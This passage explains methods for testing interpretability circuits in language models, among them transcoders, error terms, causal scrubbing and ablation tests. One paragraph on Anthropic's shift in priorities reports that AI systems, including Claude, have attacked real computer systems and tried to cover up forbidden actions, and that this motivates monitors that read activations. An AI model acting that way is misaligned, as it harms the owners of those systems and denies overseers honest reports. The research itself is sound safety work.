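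A harder objection to answer is that one case study is weak evidence. The licence example may show only that this CLT missed one group of features. Nobody knows how Gemma completes the sentence, and the researchers accept that the CLT could be right and the per-layer account wrong. The steering results make this less likely for the verb features, because they show that those features affect the model's output, but they don't show that CLTs often make the same mistake. The toy model also has so few inputs that a small lookup table can cover them, and an equivalent table for a language model might be far too large to learn.

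### What transcoders found on the greater-than task

The greater-than task, predicting a war's end year, is a useful check because researchers had already described the neurons GPT-2 small uses for it. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder. They ranked the transcoder's features, and separately the MLP's neurons, by how much their activations varied over 100 prompts with different starting years. They then kept only the top few of each and set the rest to zero.

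With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features performed better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance because it promoted all years about equally. Even with all of its features, the transcoder didn't recover the model's full performance. The most variable features respond to starting years in a certain range and promote the years after it, much as in the earlier account, and they get their input through head 9.1, which the earlier circuit includes.

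Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a less tidy result from a CLT. Goodfire, an interpretability company, selected influential features on a single prompt with the starting year 1711, then measured which end years each feature promotes for about 100 starting years:

| What the feature does | Starting years for which it does so |
|---|---|
| Promotes years above 60 most strongly | Almost any, with little change between them |
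| Promotes years from about 10 to 30 | 06 to 14 |
| Promotes years around 11 | 11 only |
| Promotes even years and suppresses odd ones | Odd years |
| Promotes early years, against the task | Years before 27 |

The neurons in the earlier circuit promote different outputs depending on the starting year. The feature in the top row promotes nearly the same outputs whatever the starting year, so it can promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. Other features cover such a narrow range that Goodfire compares them to special-case lookups. Some, including one for multiples of five, have no clear counterpart in the earlier work.

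These differences don't show that the CLT is wrong. A large set of narrow features could add up to the same comparison that the neurons make. Goodfire also suggests that choosing features on many prompts might give a cleaner picture, and that measuring each feature alone misses how features interact. The analysis didn't test the effect of changing these features in GPT-2, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the model uses them.

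Findings about addition differ in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. They attribute the difference to transcoder training, which they say preserves information but not geometry and can therefore "shatter" a smooth structure into many separate pieces. Each graph also describes only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but a general method for adding any two numbers may become visible only across many prompts.

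### What the error terms do

Error terms supply everything the CLT fails to reproduce. In a graph, they appear as nodes with outputs but no inputs, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written with scrambled capital letters, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues report that error terms block the important paths in many graphs.

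Making the replacement model's outputs more accurate doesn't necessarily mean its features explain more of how the model produces them. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, and the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens instead of to error terms, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

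Little is known about what error terms contain. The most informative experiments came from an AI Safety Camp project that used sparse autoencoders, rather than transcoders, in Gemma-2-2B. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls".

When the researchers replaced the error terms at the last token with averages in all but the last two layers, the model kept only 13% of its performance on the task. They then restored about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, and performance rose to 75–85%. Much of the error terms' effect on the answer therefore seems to pass through features that the autoencoders capture in later layers.

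The researchers favour the explanation that the error terms hold features the model is still building up over several layers. The error terms might also hold complete features that every autoencoder missed, or older, partly redundant versions of the same mechanism. Averaging the error terms in only a few neighbouring layers did little damage, but averaging them across layers 11 to 18 reduced performance to about 30%. Self-repair makes the smaller experiments hard to interpret, and all the results come from one task. They still show that error terms aren't just noise, at least here, and that ignoring them can leave out a large part of the computation.

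### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that complete mechanistic accounts were no longer its main focus. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but it now prefers research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

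Most of Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs now. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on their text is riskier. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

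The decision does not judge whether transcoders are faithful, though Lindsey does say that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Methods that translate internal activity into text seem more tractable, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Researchers can test a monitor built on these methods against known cases of bad behaviour, so it can be useful even if nobody can identify every step between the prompt and the answer.

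## Choosing between circuits that fit equally well

A circuit may give the same answers as the model, include the backups and have activations much like the full model's. If a different circuit does equally well on the same tests, a researcher still can't conclude that the model works the way the first circuit does. The inference from outputs to mechanism therefore needs its fifth premise, that no other circuit does equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) uses the term non-identifiability for cases where the observations fit more than one explanation.

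### Five working circuits in a four-neuron network

Even a very small network can have this problem. Take one that receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether they differ. Its four neurons compute

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad b = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad c = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad d = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and it answers "yes" when $y = a + b + c - 2d$ is above 0.5.

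| $x_1, x_2$ | $a + b$ | $c - 2d$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Neurons $a$ and $b$ solve the task by checking whether either number is larger than the other. Neurons $c$ and $d$ count instead, with $c$ adding up the ones and $d$ canceling the total when there are two. The difference circuit ($a$ and $b$) and the counting circuit ($c$ and $d$) each give the correct answer on all four inputs when the other two neurons are set to zero. Three of the four possible sets of three neurons also work, so the network contains five working circuits smaller than itself.

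Trying more inputs doesn't settle which pair is the better account:

| $x_1, x_2$ | Full network | Difference circuit | Counting circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The equations show that the network runs both calculations and adds the results, so each pair is half of the explanation. A completeness test would reveal that either pair alone is incomplete, because ablating it leaves all four answers unchanged.

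Trained networks have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a study that enumerated every candidate explanation in small networks trained on logical functions. The researchers found several error-free circuits in one network, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that matched one network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

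### Which tests separated the candidates

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* belongs to a series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?", which examines how to choose among such candidates. The researchers trained a small network on the same task as above, known as XOR, and listed its possible subcircuits. Several had perfect accuracy, and many of these were not contained in one another. The researchers then compared the two best candidates, numbered 34 and 44:

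| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the inputs, or move them far outside the usual range | No clear winner |
| Change neurons inside the circuit, within their normal range | 34 follows the full network slightly more closely |
| Change neurons inside the circuit, far outside their normal range | Most candidates pass |
| Change neurons outside the circuit, within their normal range | Both pass |
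| Change neurons outside the circuit, far outside their normal range | All candidates fail |

The top row compares only outputs. In a second network, trained without noise, output tests did rank some circuits above others, but the rankings conflicted because one circuit was the most robust to noise and another did best on unusual inputs.

The other rows compare the effects of interventions. If a circuit is a good account of the network, changing a neuron inside it should have the same effect on both, and changing a neuron outside it should not affect the network's answer. Extreme changes did little to distinguish the candidates. Inside the circuit, nearly every candidate looked right, probably because the changes pushed the neurons to a level where their output hardly varies. Outside the circuit, extreme changes altered the network's answer whichever candidate was tested.

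The most decisive test treats the circuit as one part and everything else in the network as its surroundings, then moves activations between a clean run and a corrupted run. The researchers asked four questions:

1. Do the circuit's clean activations restore the clean answer in a corrupted run? If so, the circuit is sufficient.
2. Do the circuit's corrupted activations destroy the answer in a clean run? If so, it is necessary.
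3. Do the surroundings' clean activations restore the answer in a corrupted run? If so, the circuit is incomplete.
4. Do the surroundings' corrupted activations destroy the answer in a clean run? If so, the circuit depends on them.

Several candidate circuits had perfect scores on sufficiency and necessity. Only the two tests involving the rest of the model distinguished a single best candidate, circuit 34. Most published tests focus on the circuit itself, so they may omit the experiments that best distinguish between competing circuits.

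Circuit 34 is a set of neurons that the researchers could connect in several ways. The best versions all had identical scores, so there was again a tie, this time between sets of edges. Circuit 34 did better than the other sets of neurons on the tests tried, in one small network. But training on XOR determines only the right answers, not the steps the network takes to reach them, so nobody knows independently of those tests that the network uses circuit 34.

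### Different circuits that do the same thing

Circuits that fit equally well may sometimes differ only in unimportant ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines copying in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the same five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixture that followed natural word frequency. For each model and each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on three fresh sets of prompts, producing 75 circuits in total.

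Most of the variation in the circuits' edges comes from repeating the search, and word frequency makes a small but reliable contribution, so differences in edges can make the circuits look more specialised than they are. In the largest model, circuits for two different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical, while circuits from two sets of prompts in the same band had an overlap of 0.39.

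The circuits' behaviour hardly differed. In the largest model, they were right 88% of the time on their own band and 86% on the others. Edges found in the circuits for at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. These shared edges include the familiar copying mechanism of previous-token and induction heads.

The averages don't show an exception in the largest model, where circuits found on rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with common words, but circuits found on common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the other circuits' edges. The asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on a second task, subject–verb agreement, so it doesn't seem to be a general effect of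 rare words.

To check that the test could detect a difference between circuits, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these, but it might miss subtler differences, particularly because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together.

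How much this non-uniqueness matters depends on the claim. All 75 circuits are compatible with the claim that Pythia copies words by matching the earlier prefix and reading what followed it. But a second search would probably contradict a claim that Pythia uses a specific list of edges, since in the largest model only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three searches. Circuits that fit equally well can also differ in the rule they follow, as the pronoun circuits with opposite rules in a single weight-sparse model did.

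### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Researchers can overlook this variation if they score circuits with edges that the search didn't select. ACDC selects individual edges, but many evaluations then keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this source-level evaluation, in contrast to edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges. If a head has 60 outgoing edges and the search selects two, the other 58 carry the head's corrupted output in edge-level evaluation. In source-level evaluation, all 60 carry its clean output, so the score includes 58 edges that aren't in the circuit.

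To measure the effect, the researchers took only the edges found in all five conditions. Accuracy across the five models ranged from 12% to 62% at edge level and from 51% to 99% at source level. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where a badly incomplete circuit looked almost perfect at source level.

These gaps come from a deliberately reduced set of edges, which left a lot of accuracy to regain. Complete circuits in the four larger models already recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy at edge level, so source-level scoring can't inflate their accuracy nearly as much. The direction of the gap can also change with the measure, as Miller and colleagues found with the IOI circuit, whose logit difference rose under edge ablation. Edge-level evaluation is still the better test of a circuit described as a set of edges, because it tests only those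 edges.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests what information the parts of a circuit carry, whereas even an edge-level score tests only which parts matter. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the method from the idea that a hypothesis about a mechanism implies which activations can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour. If a head's output encodes only whether a noun is plural, replacing its output on "doors" with its output on "keys" should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

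One of the networks the group tested is a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that it performs two checks. The count check asks whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The horizon check reads from right to left and asks whether the opening ones ever outnumber the closing ones. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the result of the count check, and head 2.1 reports the result of the horizon check. For the string `(())`, which is balanced, the test works like this:

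1. Take the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from other strings that pass the count check, such as `())(`.
2. Take the output of head 2.1 from another string that passes the horizon check, such as `()))`.
3. Take everything else that feeds the final answer from a random string.
4. Let the model finish its computation, and compare its answer with the right answer for `(())`.

Neither `())(` nor `()))` is balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "balanced". The researchers repeated this for many strings and computed

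$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the model's answers are shuffled among the strings. For this hypothesis the losses were 0.52, 0.0003 and 4.30, which gives 88%. They then changed the hypothesis or made it more detailed:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Count check in heads 1.0 and 2.0, horizon check in head 2.1 | 88% |
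| As above, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first parenthesis is an opening one | 93% |
| As above, and head 2.1 combines a separate horizon check at each position | 77% |
| As above, with a horizon check adjusted to where an earlier head really attends | 84% |
| A combined hypothesis that also says how the count check gets its input | 72% |

The 88% score did not show that the first hypothesis had missed a condition. A feature that usually agrees with the true one can still score well, because most swaps preserve both. The researchers found the missing condition by looking at individual strings, and the higher score then confirmed it.

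It is also unclear what counts as a good score. One version of the hypothesis, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0, recovered 88% of the loss. When the researchers replaced head 0.0's contribution along those paths with its output on a random string, it still recovered 84%. The four-point drop was statistically significant, so head 0.0 matters, but someone who saw only the 84% might have thought the hypothesis without it was nearly as good.

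Causal scrubbing can also accept false hypotheses. If the swaps raise the loss by 0.2 on half the strings and lower it by 0.2 on the rest, the average doesn't change and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Scoring hypotheses by the worst allowed swaps instead of the average would avoid most such cases. A hypothesis that calls every part of the model important would also get a perfect score, because it allows no informative swaps. The method therefore needs some penalty for large or vague explanations, and the same group has experimented with one.

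### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention makes a swap that should change the answer in a particular way, whereas causal scrubbing mostly makes swaps that should not change it. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one group of neurons stores the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but gives those neurons the activations they have on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If the neurons store only the first number, it should answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

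An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network such that intervening on either gives matching results. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present this as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which they say aims to find intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a model's low-level details. Because the algorithm is a simplification, it doesn't have to represent every neuron, but the variables it includes must have the same effects as the corresponding parts of the network.

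Researchers have to guess in advance which neurons correspond to which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that testing the wrong guesses can miss a causal structure that is there. Passing the test also doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits, since the enumerations of small networks found several that passed.

The strength of the evidence from a swap also depends on where the swap is made. In the copying experiments, the researchers swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different frequency bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, which they take as causal evidence that the bands share a computation. But in three of the five models, the swap worked best in the last layer. By then the stream at that position contains the answer,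 so replacing all of it would change the output even if the two bands had reached their answers in different ways. The circuits' success on each other's prompts is stronger evidence of a shared computation.

### Statistical tests

Scores such as 87% or 0.94 don't come with a threshold for success. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces them with formal tests of criteria similar in spirit to Wang and colleagues' faithfulness, completeness and minimality. For example, a circuit equivalent to the model should be equally likely to score above or below it on a random prompt. If the circuit scores above the model on 70 of 100 prompts, the researcher can reject equivalence, because an equivalent circuit would score above the model on 70 or more prompts only about four times in 100,000.

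The tests covered six circuits from the literature. Circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a network met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises this and related work as showing that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

A test like the one in the example can be both too strict and too lenient. With enough prompts, it would reject a circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 too high, even though that error hardly matters. It would accept a circuit that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half. It also compares only outputs, so two rival circuits could both pass.

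### Random and adversarial ablation

Most circuit tests ablate everything outside the circuit at once. This can hide components that matter, because their effects may cancel. In the four-neuron network, the difference circuit omits $c$ and $d$ as irrelevant, and ablating both does no harm. But ablating only $d$ makes $y = 2$ on the input (1, 1), so the network wrongly outputs "yes".

Parameter decomposition tries to rule out such cases. It splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into many small pieces, and estimates how much each piece matters on each input. If $g_i$ is that estimate for piece $i$, between 0 and 1, the stochastic version multiplies the piece by

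$$m_i = g_i + (1 - g_i)\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g_i = 1$ stays intact, while a piece with $g_i = 0$ may end up anywhere between fully ablated and fully active. Training looks for pieces and estimates that keep the network's output the same whatever the random numbers are, with as few important pieces as possible. In an adversarial version, an optimiser chooses the values of $r_i$ that do the most damage.

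Setting neurons $c$ and $d$ to random values on the input (1, 1) produces a wrong answer about 28% of the time. With thousands of pieces, the harmful combinations might be so rare that random draws almost never include them, which is the reason to search for them.

The counting circuit passes the same test, because no partial ablation of $a$ and $b$ changes any of the four answers. These neurons only raise a total that is already high enough. An experimenter who compared only answers would conclude that the network counts and that $a$ and $b$ do nothing, although they supply half of $y$ whenever the answer is "yes". Comparing $y$ would reveal their contribution, because removing them lowers it from 2 to 1. Adversarial ablation is therefore good at exposing parts that cancel, but it can miss parts that duplicate each other if the measure of behaviour is too coarse.

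Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* applies parameter decomposition to a language model and examines how the resulting pieces interact to produce its output on particular inputs. Goodfire describes the pieces as mechanistically faithful but says more work is needed to understand how networks use their parameters. The approach may help choose between the circuits that still fit equally well in the XOR network, where tests on activations couldn't distinguish different connections among the same neurons.

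### Whether the tests ask too much

Many researchers consider such tests unreasonably strict. Real components perform their functions only approximately, and swapping many activations at once can turn small imperfections into a large failure. In the parenthesis checker, for example, head 2.1 signals an imbalance if any position fails the horizon check, and the detailed hypothesis let the researchers take each position's input from a different string. With up to 40 independent strings, one false alarm was enough to make the answer wrong, even if the hypothesis was nearly right at every position. Adversarial ablation raises a similar objection because it can create states that no real input produces, such as $c = 2$ with $d = 0$ in the four-neuron network.

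The complaint is a fair objection to treating these tests as pass or fail, but it is much weaker if researchers use them to compare hypotheses. The low score for the position-by-position account led the researchers to a more accurate description of what the model checks, which raised the score from 77% to 84%. The unnatural state in the four-neuron network was also informative, because it showed that $c$ and $d$ were both active and cancelling each other. A single ablation of the whole complement would have shown neither result.

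Researchers can make the tests less harsh by ignoring differences below a stated size, or by restricting the adversary to activations that occur on real prompts. If one of two rival circuits does much better under the same swaps, the strictness of the test is unlikely to explain the difference, unless the swaps are more unnatural for one circuit than for the other.

### Actual steps or good predictions

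The argument about strictness stems from a disagreement about what a circuit is for. On one view, only the steps the model actually takes can explain its behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) recommends that interpretability researchers adopt the definition of a mechanism used in the study of causality, a chain leading from a cause to its effect. By this standard, a circuit that gets the right answers through a different chain is wrong. The cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step in a logical task is an example, although its outputs matched the model's.

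On the other view, a circuit is good enough if it predicts what the model does on new inputs and under intervention. Predicting or controlling a model's behaviour may not require a unique explanation, and scientists in other fields sometimes work with several theories that fit the same facts. The copying circuits support this view, since a researcher could use almost any of them to predict the model's answers. The view appeals less to someone who wants to understand the model, because two circuits that make the same predictions can still suggest different accounts of how it works.

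Most of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify which interventions the circuit has to predict. If it has to predict the effect of changing any component in the model, very few circuits with the wrong steps will pass. The difference circuit, for example, would fail if someone ablated $d$. Much coarser circuits, including ones that leave out a parallel mechanism, will pass if they have to predict only the effects of changing the components they name.

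The view that only the model's actual steps count is hard to apply because researchers have to find those steps by experiment, and ablation can miss pathways that duplicate each other. Researchers can also describe the same steps at many levels of detail, from individual multiplications to "find the repeated name". The view doesn't specify which level to use, so a claim that a circuit is the right one has to state its level. For copying in Pythia, the evidence is good for previous-token and induction heads but poor for individual edges.
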